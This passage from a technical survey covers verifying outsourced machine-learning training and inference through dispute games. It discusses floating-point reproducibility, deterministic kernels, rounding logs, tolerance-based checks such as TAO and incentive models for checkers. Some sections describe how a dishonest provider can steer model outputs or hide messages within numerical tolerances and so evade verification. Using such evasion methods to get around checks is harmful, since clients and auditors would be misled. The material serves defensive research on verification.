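The order also depends on whether a model generates a text token by token or reads the finished text all at once. This affects the earlier shortcut of having a challenger check a whole answer in parallel. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B using vLLM, another serving program, with its standard settings. The model's scores for the next token matched exactly in only 53 of 384 cases.

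Two machines can produce different results even when they perform operations in the same order. Some hardware can compute a × b + c as one "fused" instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, when computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 with three significant digits, separate instructions round 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting and give 0, while a fused instruction subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0001. Donaghy and colleagues note that compilers use fused instructions only on some hardware. Apple's GPUs also replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. Most machine learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it only makes results repeatable on the same machine.

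### How a rounding difference misleads the referee

A rounding difference can lead the search to a step that both parties ran honestly, and the referee then rejects whichever party rounded differently from its own machine. This can protect a dishonest provider. Suppose the provider slips a poisoned document into step 5,230 of a training run, and an honest challenger reruns the job on a different type of GPU. Their states will probably differ after step 1 because of rounding, so the search ends there and the referee never checks step 5,230. If the provider uses the same hardware as the referee, the referee rejects the honest challenger.

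An honest provider can even contradict itself. If its GPU adds the numbers in a different order when the provider reruns part of the training for a Verde dispute, the new hash won't match the one it already sent, and the provider will appear to have cheated.

Differences in the weights can also grow during training, as Srivastava and colleagues found when they trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Models trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy and still give very different predictions.

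There are three main ways to make honest machines agree exactly: use integers, fix the order of operations, or have the challenger copy the provider's rounding. A referee could instead accept small differences, but it would then have to tell rounding errors from cheating.

### Integer arithmetic

Integers add up to the same total in any order. If the three-digit machine counted in thousandths, it would compute 1,000 + 4 + 4 = 1,008 in either order. This is fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of some small unit. Products have extra digits, so the program still has to round, but it can round at specified steps and by a stated rule.

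opML combines fixed-point arithmetic with software floating point, which carries out floating-point operations using integer instructions so that each one rounds the same way on every machine. Software floating point doesn't fix the order of operations, so opML's fast GPU code and its virtual-machine code would still have to add in the same order. In the matrix multiplication code that Conway and colleagues published, both versions use integers, which avoids the problem. They expect fixed-point arithmetic to cause only a minimal loss of accuracy.

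*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) measures how much changes when a language model runs entirely in integers. Its program, tritify, rounds each weight to one of 531,441 levels and looks up functions such as the exponential in tables. An Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor produced identical outputs for a model with half a billion parameters. The integer and floating-point versions ranked the same next token first at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. These mismatches don't affect a dispute if everyone has agreed to run the integer version, but the client then gets a slightly different model from the published one.

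Karim also ran GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, on three machines and got output identical to that from a single machine. However, the method uses a lot of memory and is slow. GLM-4.5-Air's weights took up 427 GB, twice as much as in the usual 16-bit formats. Processing 512 tokens with the half-billion-parameter model took 11.4 seconds, even after optimization. Karim claims no speed advantage over floating point, has tested the GPU version only on a single matrix multiplication, and does not cover training.

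### A fixed order of operations

Floating-point addition gives the same result every time if the order and the rounding rules stay the same. RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, fixes the order only where it matters. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, it works roughly like this:

```
for each row i of A:             # in any order, or all at once
    for each column j of B:      # in any order, or all at once
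        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K:    # always in this order
            total = total + A[i,k] * B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

The entries of C don't depend on one another, so the GPU can compute them in parallel. Only the additions within each entry must run in order. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces almost 17 million entries, enough to keep a GPU busy. Two 256-by-256 matrices produce only 65,536, so splitting up the individual sums would save more time, but RepOps doesn't allow that.

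RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and cosine. The later version that Donaghy and colleagues used for OPEN-1B avoids fused instructions. It also replaces numbers very close to zero with zero on all hardware, because Apple's GPUs do so anyway. Microsoft's earlier *RepDL* similarly fixes the order of operations and requires correct rounding, which means each function must return the representable number closest to the true answer.

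Arun and colleagues measured how much longer models took with RepOps than with ordinary PyTorch:

| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

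DistilBERT performs worse because its matrices are small and it uses several operators that Arun and colleagues had not optimized. The fine-tuning figure is for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

These figures probably understate the slowdown for a typical client, because both sides of the comparison use FP32. Developers usually run large models in 16-bit formats, and an A100's rated speed is about 16 times as high for 16-bit matrix multiplication as for ordinary FP32 arithmetic. The fivefold slowdown in the OPEN-1B training run may be a better guide.

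### Copying the provider's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in any order. Both parties compute in FP64, which has more than twice as many digits as FP32, and round to FP32 after each layer. The order of additions affects only the last few digits of the FP64 result, so rounding usually removes the difference. The rounded results still differ when the two FP64 results fall on opposite sides of a midpoint between two adjacent FP32 numbers.

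The provider therefore keeps a log of whether it rounded each value up or down, and the challenger follows it. But the challenger can't follow it every time, as an example with rounding to whole numbers shows:

| Provider computes | Challenger computes | Result if the challenger copies the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4999, rounds down to 7 | 7.5001, would round up to 8 | 7, which matches |
| 7.0001, rounds down to 7 | 6.9999, would round up to 7 | 6, which does not match |

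To avoid the second case, the provider logs a direction only if its value is further than a threshold τ from the number it rounds to. Otherwise, it logs "ignore", and the challenger rounds as usual. With τ = 0.25, the provider would log "down" and "ignore" for these two values. Srivastava and colleagues set τ separately for each kind of layer, as a fraction of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers. They used 0.305 for convolutions, where results differ most between GPUs, and 0.499 for normalization layers, where they hardly differ.

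The tests used three GPUs: an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti. They covered training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Every pairing of provider and challenger ended with identical weights, which rounding to FP32 without a log did not achieve. Logging made the provider's training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and following the log made the challenger's take 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

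Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3⁵ = 243). Even so, the compressed log came to 18–20 MB per training step for GPT-2 and over 90 MB for ResNet-50. At 512 tokens per step, one pass through GPT-2's 1.1-million-token training text takes about 2,150 steps and produces roughly 40 GB of logs, although the model itself takes up less than half a gigabyte. The challenger needed only about 21 corrections per GPT-2 step, out of some 92 million entries, but nobody knows in advance which entries it will need.

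A dishonest provider can abuse the log if it knows which GPU the challenger will use. It can find the n values where the challenger will follow either direction, work out the 2ⁿ models that the different choices lead to, and pick the one it likes best. The GPT-2 run had only 21 corrections per step, which Srivastava and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but that adds up to about 45,000 over the whole run, or 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible models.

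Their better argument is that these models are all very similar. The provider still has to use the right data and settings, so it can't plant an arbitrary backdoor. The GPU differences they measured also had less effect than changing the order of the training data. They conclude that a client who would accept any order should accept any of these models. This is less reassuring for a client who fixes the order in advance, as Verde requires. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what a provider could achieve by choosing its rounding carefully.

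### RepOps against rounding logs

Arun and colleagues' most serious objection to the logging method is that nothing guarantees that two GPUs will differ only in the extra digits of the higher-precision format. Srivastava and colleagues chose their thresholds by experiment and found no failures, but they tested only three types of GPU, all from NVIDIA. An unusual sum on another GPU could exceed the threshold and make an honest party lose. RepOps doesn't depend on the differences between GPUs staying within a limit.

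A second objection is the size of the logs, which Arun and colleagues put at 18 MB per step for GPT-2. The model they tested had 117 million parameters, although they report 1.5 billion. The log has an entry for every number that a layer outputs, so a larger model would need a larger log, and the objection is stronger than they realized.

The paper also says that RepOps works with any lower precision. This was still mostly a plan, since the library supported only FP32 at the time, and the paper also notes that fewer GPUs follow the common standard for FP16.

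They concede that the logging method has lower overhead for training, although the two groups used different models and GPUs. Another drawback of logging is that the challenger cannot reproduce the run until the provider hands over the log, whereas with RepOps the challenger needs only the client's instructions.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Reproducible inference has progressed a lot since September 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant kernels. These add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In the example with four numbers, they would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the sum saves no time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave identical output in 1,000 runs with these kernels, which lowered throughput by about 61.5%. SGLang's developers reduced the loss to about 34%.

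The slowdown can be much larger on other models and workloads. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut throughput by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output slowed the others in its batch, and total throughput fell by 56%. The paper's system instead generates text with the fast kernels, checks it with a slower deterministic pass, and rolls back if the two outputs disagree. It checks only the requests that need deterministic output, so other requests are slowed less.

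CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the fast kernels and always gives them a batch of the same size. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates text in batches of 256, filling any empty slots with dummy requests. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. This works well for a busy provider, but a challenger who wants to check one answer would have to run it in a batch with 255 dummy requests.

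Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between them. Their system, Detent, finds the few settings that control the switching and fixes them before the server starts. On two models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, each running on four H100 GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The best settings depend on the workload, so a provider using Detent in a dispute game would have to publish its settings for challengers to copy.

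Much of this work was done for reasons unrelated to dishonest providers. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another trains the model on them, and rounding differences between the two can make training collapse. When Xin and colleagues had a trainer recompute the probabilities of generated tokens with standard software, only 1.0% to 47.7% matched exactly. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a system for making the two programs agree to the last bit. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, partly to make debugging easier, and describes the slowdown as minimal. AI companies therefore have their own reasons to make computation reproducible, which makes dispute games cheaper to adopt.

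The deterministic modes are not fully reliable. Qin and colleagues tested them on one GPU while varying the batch and how the software split long prompts and used stored results. vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, every vLLM and SGLang configuration they tried failed some comparisons of each kind. With one vLLM configuration, reading a text and generating it gave the same scores in only 5 of 384 cases.

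An honest party that relied on such a mode could lose a dispute. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that none of these variations affects the output, given certain assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs on only one GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Several GPUs and different GPUs

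As with gradients in training, the number of GPUs that share a model's work affects the order of the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by adding numbers in a fixed binary tree. Eight numbers are always added as ((1st + 2nd) + (3rd + 4th)) + ((5th + 6th) + (7th + 8th)). One GPU can do all the additions, or two GPUs can add one half each and then combine their sums. The result is the same either way, so a challenger could check a provider's work with fewer GPUs, as long as the model fits into their memory.

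Results from different types of GPU are harder to reconcile, especially in the low-precision formats that make large models affordable. Most of the speed in these formats comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) found that these circuits do not follow the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic and differ between generations. For FP16 inputs, a V100 adds four products at a time before rounding, while an A100 adds eight. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments showing that the V100, A100 and H100 keep 24, 25 and 26 bits, respectively, while adding. The adding and rounding happen inside a single instruction, so software can't remove these differences by reordering the additions.

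Batch-invariant kernels don't solve this problem. CoRun and Vosti explicitly do not guarantee agreement across different hardware. To get it, a developer can either do floating-point work without tensor cores, which is slow, or use integers, which add up exactly in any order. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B with 8-bit integer quantization, and anyone can replay its steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Their list of supported hardware does not include AMD's GPUs.

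Khattak and Mikaitis wrote software that imitates the tensor cores of eleven NVIDIA GPUs, and refined it until it matched the real circuits bit for bit on large sets of random inputs. A referee without a GPU could use software like this to recompute a disputed operation exactly as the provider's GPU should have done it. Random tests can miss rare cases, though. A challenger would also still need the provider's type of GPU, or a very slow simulation of it, to rerun the whole job.

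The simplest solution is to require everyone to use the same hardware. *EigenAI* describes a service that runs language models on one fixed GPU architecture, so a verifier can check an answer by rerunning the model and comparing the bytes. This keeps tensor cores usable, but it excludes any challenger who doesn't have that GPU. It also makes everyone depend on the same manufacturer, so every party would reproduce the same hardware faults.

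Most of these methods are for language models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that image generators also give different results depending on the batch, and identified no comparable fix that anyone had tested on them.

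## Accepting results within a numerical tolerance

Requiring honest machines to produce identical results either slows them down or limits which hardware can take part. A referee could instead accept small differences, but some researchers doubt that dispute games can work this way. *Game of Coding* (2026) calls optimistic verification ineffective for approximate computing because even honest parties get different results. *EigenAI* warns that without identical results, disputes would depend on probabilistic agreement.

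The main difficulty is that the first difference no longer means anything. Suppose two parties run the same six operators on different GPUs, and the provider tampers with the fourth:

| Operator | Largest difference between the runs | Largest difference expected from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.000002 | 0.000005 |
| 3 | 0.000002 | 0.000008 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.000008 |
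| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

A search for differing hashes stops at operator 1, where both parties were honest. To find operator 4, the parties need a limit on the difference at each operator and must look for the first operator that exceeds its limit. Operators 5 and 6 exceed their limits too, but only because they received bad input. The parties also have to compare the numbers themselves, since hashes show whether two results are identical but not how far apart they are.

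*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds a dispute game on limits of this kind. It is designed for models that challengers can rerun, such as those with public weights. The model's owner publishes Merkle roots of the weights and the graph, along with tolerances for every operator. A provider then runs the model on a GPU of its choice and posts a hash of the input and output, which opens the challenge window. TAO derives one set of tolerances from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and measures another on real GPUs.

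### Bounds from the rules of arithmetic

Rounding the result of one addition or multiplication changes it by at most a fixed fraction u, called the unit roundoff. For FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, and each can contribute an error. If s is the true sum and ŝ the computed one, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

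For a sum of 4,096 numbers, (n − 1)u is 4,095 / 16,777,216, and γ comes to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The error reaches this limit only if nearly every rounding goes the same way by the largest possible amount. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel. Yao and colleagues therefore also use a probabilistic bound, in which γ is about 4u√(n − 1). Under these assumptions, it holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers, γ is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, one-sixteenth of its worst-case value.

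Both bounds can still be loose, because they grow with the absolute values even when positive and negative numbers cancel. If each of the 4,096 numbers is either 0.01 or −0.01, the absolute values add up to 41. The worst-case bound is then 0.01, and the probabilistic bound is 0.0006. With random signs, the sum is typically about 0.64, so the worst-case bound allows an error of 1.6% of the sum.

The bound can be tighter if the order of additions is known. When a chip adds 4,096 numbers in a balanced tree, each number passes through only 12 additions, so the bound falls to about 12u, some 340 times lower. *DTX* (2026), which describes a design for a training chip that adds this way, argues for setting the tolerance from this tighter bound. TAO cannot rely on a particular order because it lets providers choose their hardware.

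Many operators involve several kinds of arithmetic. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, subtracts the largest score, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides by the total. Each step passes on earlier errors and adds its own. Yao and colleagues worked out error bounds for softmax and 35 other common operators. They do not carry the bounds from one operator to the next, which they consider impractical in deep networks.

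### Thresholds measured on four GPUs

To measure how much results differ between honest machines, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operator, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs number by number and recorded percentiles of the absolute and relative differences. They kept the largest value of each percentile across all inputs and GPU pairs, then tripled it as a safety margin.

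The percentiles limit how a provider can spread an error over an operator's output. Suppose the threshold is 0.000001 for the median difference and 0.00005 for the largest. A provider that shifts every number by 0.00002 stays below the second threshold but exceeds the first.

For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. In Qwen3-8B, most differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². For the image classifier ResNet-152, the differences and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵.

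Yao and colleagues judged 50 inputs to be enough because the running medians of their measurements had almost stopped changing. This is not entirely convincing, because the thresholds come from the largest measurements, and 50 inputs can easily miss a rare large one. The safety margin may make up for that, but its value of three was chosen by judgement rather than calculated.

### From the whole graph to one operator

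A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if its output differs from the provider's by more than the measured thresholds. The provider then divides the graph into N consecutive parts. For each part, it posts hashes of the inputs and outputs, with Merkle proofs that the operators and weights belong to the published model.

The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first whose output differs from the provider's by more than the thresholds allow. By doing so, it accepts all the earlier parts and the provider's numbers as the input to the disputed part, even if its own are slightly different. The provider then divides the disputed part again, and the two repeat this until a single operator remains.

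In the final check, the provider must first prove that its output lies within the theoretical bound around a reference result, and it loses if it cannot. Because the bound is loose, a dishonest output may still pass. If the output passes, committee members each rerun the operator on the agreed input and vote on whether the provider's output is within the measured thresholds.

This vote depends on an honest majority, which refereed delegation does not need. A dishonest majority could not protect a provider whose error exceeds the theoretical bound, because that provider loses without a vote. But it could approve any smaller error, and it could also convict an honest provider. Committee members only have to run one operator, so they can use much weaker hardware than the provider, which should make it easier to find enough of them.

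### Attacks within the tolerances

Yao and colleagues tested whether a provider could change a model's answer without exceeding the tolerances. Their attacker knows the model, the input and all the thresholds. It cannot change the weights, but it can add small errors to the operators' outputs. It uses an optimization method to find errors that favour a chosen wrong answer. For each input they tried five wrong answers, ranging from almost as likely as the model's original answer to very unlikely. They made 1,250 attempts per model against the measured thresholds and 2,500 against the theoretical bounds.

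| Model | Success under measured thresholds | Under probabilistic bounds | Under worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

No attack succeeded under the measured thresholds, even when Yao and colleagues doubled or tripled them. With tripled thresholds, the failed attacks closed at most 12% of the gap between the original answer and the wrong one, averaged over each of the five groups of wrong answers. Under the probabilistic bounds, failed attacks on Qwen3-8B closed up to 40% of the gap. The probabilistic bounds alone are therefore not safe enough for a language model, and TAO depends on its committee.

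The thresholds also produced no false accusations in 1,000 honest runs per model. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false accusations per million checked answers. The test inputs for each model came from a single standard dataset, so the tests provide little evidence about unusual prompts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that numerical differences from new GPUs or software could exceed the thresholds and start disputes between honest parties. They suggest limiting providers to approved configurations and updating the thresholds when a new configuration is added.

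### What TAO costs

TAO barely slows an undisputed run. Providers use their usual GPU programs with some deterministic settings turned on, which made Qwen3-8B 0.3% slower. By comparison, RepOps nearly doubled the running time of Llama-8B. But both figures are for FP32, so neither includes the slowdown from using FP32 instead of a 16-bit format.

Disputes are also affordable. With the graph divided in two each time, they cost:

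| Model | Steps | Challenger's extra computation, in forward passes | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 1.98 million |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.98 million |
| Stable Diffusion | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 2.07 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 2.16 million |

The amount of computation varies because some parts of a graph contain much heavier operators than others. A dispute uses about as much gas as 100 simple Ethereum payments, compared with 11 for posting an undisputed result. Dividing the graph into 12 or more parts reduced a dispute over BERT-large from about 11 rounds to three. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 parts, since larger numbers save little more time. They left out network delays, which would make the number of rounds matter more.

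### Errors too small to blame on anyone

If every operator's output is exactly right, the final answer is right too, but if each output only has to be approximately right, the final answer can be badly wrong. Zamir (2026) proved this in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*. For any network of a common simple type, Zamir constructed another that gives identical outputs when run exactly, but lets a provider steer the final output to any value in the normal range while keeping every layer within the tolerance.

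The altered network contains extra channels that stay at zero when the provider computes honestly. Suppose the network's outputs lie between −20 and 20 and the tolerance is 0.001. The provider puts an error of 0.001 into an extra channel at the first layer, and the next 18 layers each double it, to about 262. The last layer multiplies this by 0.15 and adds the result, about 40, to the output, which is enough to move the output from one end of its range to the other. The provider computes every layer after the first correctly, and the weights of 2 and 0.15 would not stand out. If the tolerance were a thousand times smaller, the provider would need only ten more layers.

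This construction is dangerous mainly when a dishonest party supplies the model. A client can avoid it by specifying a well-known public model, but ordinary models can have similar weaknesses. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a cryptographic proof system for language models, discusses Zamir's result but does not determine how much the approximations in its own checks could affect the generated text.

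In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, using their own implementation of TAO's measured thresholds. Five workers each ran part of a model, and one cheated by introducing errors no larger overall than the typical differences between results from an A100 and an H100. Random errors of that size hardly affected the models' answers, but deliberately chosen ones reduced success rates on maths, coding and instruction-following tasks from 71–98% to 3% on average.

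TAO's checks accepted all the honest runs. When the first worker cheated, the results were:

| Model | Accepted | Rejected, but cheat not identified | Rejected and cheat identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentile thresholds seem to have helped with Gemma. Its errors in honest runs are concentrated in a few positions, so an error spread over many positions was detectable even though its total size was normal. But when Shi and colleagues moved the cheat to the second, third or fourth worker, the check identified it in only 30% to 80% of cases.

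The runs that the check rejected without identifying the cheat would be a serious problem in a dispute. The errors were within tolerance where they began and became noticeable only in later layers. In TAO's game, the search would presumably end at a later operator, which the provider had computed correctly from its input. The committee would find nothing wrong, and the honest challenger would lose. Instead of playing out the game, Shi and colleagues told the checker where the cheating had taken place and applied TAO's thresholds there, which should have made identification easier.

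A client with its own trusted run can refuse a result without knowing where the error began. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, comparing compressed versions of a model's internal values with those from a trusted run. It rejected at least 98.9% of the attacked runs for each model, although it never identified the cheat. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses a fingerprint of 128 large internal values for every 32 tokens. It missed just over half the attacked runs on Qwen and all of those on Muse.

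Shi and colleagues' results differ greatly from the 0% in Yao and colleagues' tests. The attacks had different aims, but the number format probably matters too. Shi and colleagues used BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. One rounding in BF16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, which is 65,536 times the limit for FP32. Honest runs therefore differ more in BF16 and need wider thresholds. Jin and colleagues also found that BF16 errors were too large for meaningful guarantees when they recomputed parts of a model. TAO's tests are therefore good evidence for FP32 but weak evidence for the 16-bit formats that providers normally use for large models.

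### When a tiny difference changes the text

Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on predicting a single token. In a longer answer, a rounding difference can change which token the model picks. If "cat" scores 12.00001 and "dog" 12.00002, another GPU may reverse the order. The rest of the answer can then differ too, so an auditor needs a way to keep the two runs aligned, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes.

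For close calls, Yao and colleagues propose a tie-break rule that everyone agrees on beforehand, such as taking the first token in alphabetical order. Honest parties would then both choose "cat". The rule makes disagreements rarer but does not eliminate them, because rounding can also affect whether a gap is small enough to count as a close call. If the cut-off is 0.001, one GPU may compute a gap of 0.00099 and apply the rule while another computes 0.00101 and does not.

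An auditor can avoid much of this problem by following the provider's text instead of generating its own, and checking whether each token was plausible given the text before it. Karvonen and colleagues compare the provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted run that uses the same random seed, which leaves the provider little freedom in choosing tokens. From 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had rounded the model's weights to four bits to save money. A provider that changes only a few tokens would be harder to catch this way.

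### Errors that build up in training

Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by searching first for the earliest training step outside the tolerance and then for the operator within that step. They have not tested this, and training gives small errors much more time to accumulate. Jin and colleagues found that the differences grew when they recomputed more training steps at a time.

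Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that choosing a wider tolerance does not solve the problem. They studied training that adds noise to protect individuals' data. A provider may be tempted to leave out the noise because it makes the model less accurate. In their system, an untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and a secure area of an ordinary processor recomputes a random sample of them, about one step in ten in the main tests.

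The two results were almost identical on most steps but could differ ten times as much on rare ones. A tolerance set for most steps would therefore reject honest runs, but widening it to cover the rare steps would let a dishonest provider alter the model a little more at every step.

Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total. The processor adds the difference from each step it checks and stops the training if the total exceeds a limit. If a difference is unusually large, the processor repeats the calculation in FP64 to see whether rounding could explain it. It accepts only a limited number of these exceptions.

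This limits the total error over the whole run. For GPT-2, a provider has at most a 5% chance of introducing undetected errors that add up to more than 9.5 times the largest gradient the system allows in one step. The language-model runs had thousands of steps, so without a limit on the total, errors could have added up to far more. The checks made training these models take 4.4% to 14.9% longer. A dispute game could also use a running total, but it would need an equivalent of the secure processor, which secretly chooses the steps to check.

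*SciCheck* instead sets its tolerance separately for each kind of model. The verifier first reruns segments of its own honest training and measures how much the results vary. Using this tolerance and its statistical tests, the system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large language model.

### Using rounding errors as evidence

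Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, objects to approximate matching because a provider could hide activity within the tolerance, for example by encoding secret messages in its outputs or processing undeclared requests in the same batch. Cankaya instead uses software that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU and reproduces their results exactly. The provider can keep its usual fast settings as long as it records the details needed for a rerun and avoids operations in which the order of additions varies from run to run. The rounding errors then provide evidence of which hardware and software the provider used.

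Such software might also replace TAO's committee, since TAO's providers already commit to their type of GPU and software versions when they post a result. This would remove the need for an honest majority, but a search based on tolerances could still lead the referee to the wrong operator.

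## Why anyone would check: honest parties, incentives and collusion

A dispute game begins only if somebody reruns the computation and objects. Conway and colleagues calculate opML's safety as the probability that at least one of m checkers is honest, which is 1 − p^m if each is dishonest with probability p. With ten checkers and p = 1/2, this probability is 1 − 1/1,024, or 99.9%. The probability that most of the ten are honest is only 38%.

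The formula assumes that the checkers fail independently. Suppose that all ten rerun the model with the same software, and that there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that hides the provider's cheating. The probability of an effective check is then at most 95%, however many checkers there are. Ten checkers in one data centre could also fail together if it were compromised. Ten accounts with one owner amount to a single checker, who is honest half the time, and a client on a blockchain may not know this because it sees only the accounts. Some ways of achieving bitwise reproducibility make shared failures more likely, because they require everyone to use the same software or the same type of GPU.

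The formula also assumes that honest checkers check every result. If each honest checker looks at only one result in five, the chance that at least one of the ten catches a given false result falls to 65%. Teutsch and Reitwießner doubt that anyone would check without pay, except on high-stakes tasks, where they expect people with money at risk to check for their own sake.

### The verifier's dilemma

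Luu, Teutsch and colleagues called this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). They were describing the blockchain miners mentioned earlier, who gain by skipping long checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a fork that disrupted Bitcoin on 4 July 2015. The dilemma also applies to a provider and a challenger. If the provider never cheats, the challenger wastes money by checking, but if nobody checks, the provider has no incentive to be honest.

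Conway and colleagues model this as a game between a provider and one checker, with five quantities:

- C: the cost of running the computation, for either party
- R: the checker's reward for exposing a false result
- L: the checker's loss if a false result stands
- B: the provider's gain from a false result that stands
- S: the provider's bond

| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
|---|---|---|
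| Checker checks | checker R − C, provider −S | checker −C, provider −C |
| Checker does not check | checker −L, provider B | checker 0, provider −C |

Neither party has a choice that is always best, so in equilibrium each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If the provider cheats with probability p, the checker earns pR − C on average by checking and −pL by not checking. These are equal when p = C/(R + L). If the checker checks with probability q, the provider earns (1 − q)B − qS on average by cheating and −C by being honest. These are equal when q = (B + C)/(B + S). The paper's theorem gives the denominator of q as R + S, but its equations lead to B + S.

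With C = 1, R = 60, L = 40, B = 20 and S = 100, the provider cheats 1% of the time and the checker checks 17.5% of the time. About one result in 120 is false but still accepted. The checker loses 0.4 per result on average whether it checks or not, so it would rather not take part unless somebody pays it.

The obvious remedy is a larger bond, but on its own it does not help:

| Bond (S) | Provider cheats | Checker checks | False results that stand |
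|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 17.5% | 0.83% |
| 200 | 1% | 9.5% | 0.90% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.1% | 0.98% |

When the provider would lose more if caught cheating, a lower checking rate is enough to keep it indifferent between cheating and being honest. The cheating rate stays the same because it depends only on the checker's costs and rewards. To reduce cheating, the designer has to make checking cheaper, reward it better, or make it more costly to miss a false result.

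In practice, the reward usually comes out of the bond, so the two rise together. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) analyse this case in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, with an example in which a check costs $1, a successful attacker steals $1 billion, the attacker's deposit is $1 million, and a checker who misses the theft loses $100,000. A single checker checks 99.9% of claims, and about one claim in 1.1 million is false. A theft succeeds about once in a billion claims, for an average loss of 91 cents per claim. By their formula, raising the deposit to $10 million would make theft slightly more likely, and the likelihood would start to fall only above that amount.

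Mamageishvili and Felten find that if everyone acts for profit, the chance that at least one party checks is the same however many checkers there are, because each relies on the others. This contradicts the lesson drawn from 1 − p^m. With 12 checkers in the example, each checks only 44% of the time, and the attacker makes false claims almost six times as often. They therefore recommend as few checkers as possible, but more than one in case some go offline. If a sole checker went offline, nobody would check, whereas unexpectedly losing two of the 12 would raise the chance that nobody checks from 0.1% to 0.3%.

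These models describe people who care only about money and know one another's costs. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model because some checkers are altruistic or want to protect their reputation.

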